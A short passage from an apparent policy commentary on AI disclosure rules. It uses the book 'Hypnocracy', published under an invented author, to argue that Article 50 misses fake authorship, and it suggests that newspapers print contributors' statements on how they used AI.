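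*Hypnocracy* might well have qualified for the exception if the rule had applied in January 2025, because its publisher took responsibility for the book and Andrea Colamedici worked closely on the text. Article 50 does not deal with invented authors. An AI label would have left readers believing in a philosopher from Hong Kong unless it also named Colamedici as the man who produced the book.

Newspapers could fill much of this gap without a new law by asking contributors how they used AI and printing the answer below the article. Contributors would still have a reason to play down AI's role, but hiding it would mean lying to an editor, which is riskier than saying nothing to readers. Readers could also hold the author to a line such as "The author drafted this article with ChatGPT and has checked every claim".
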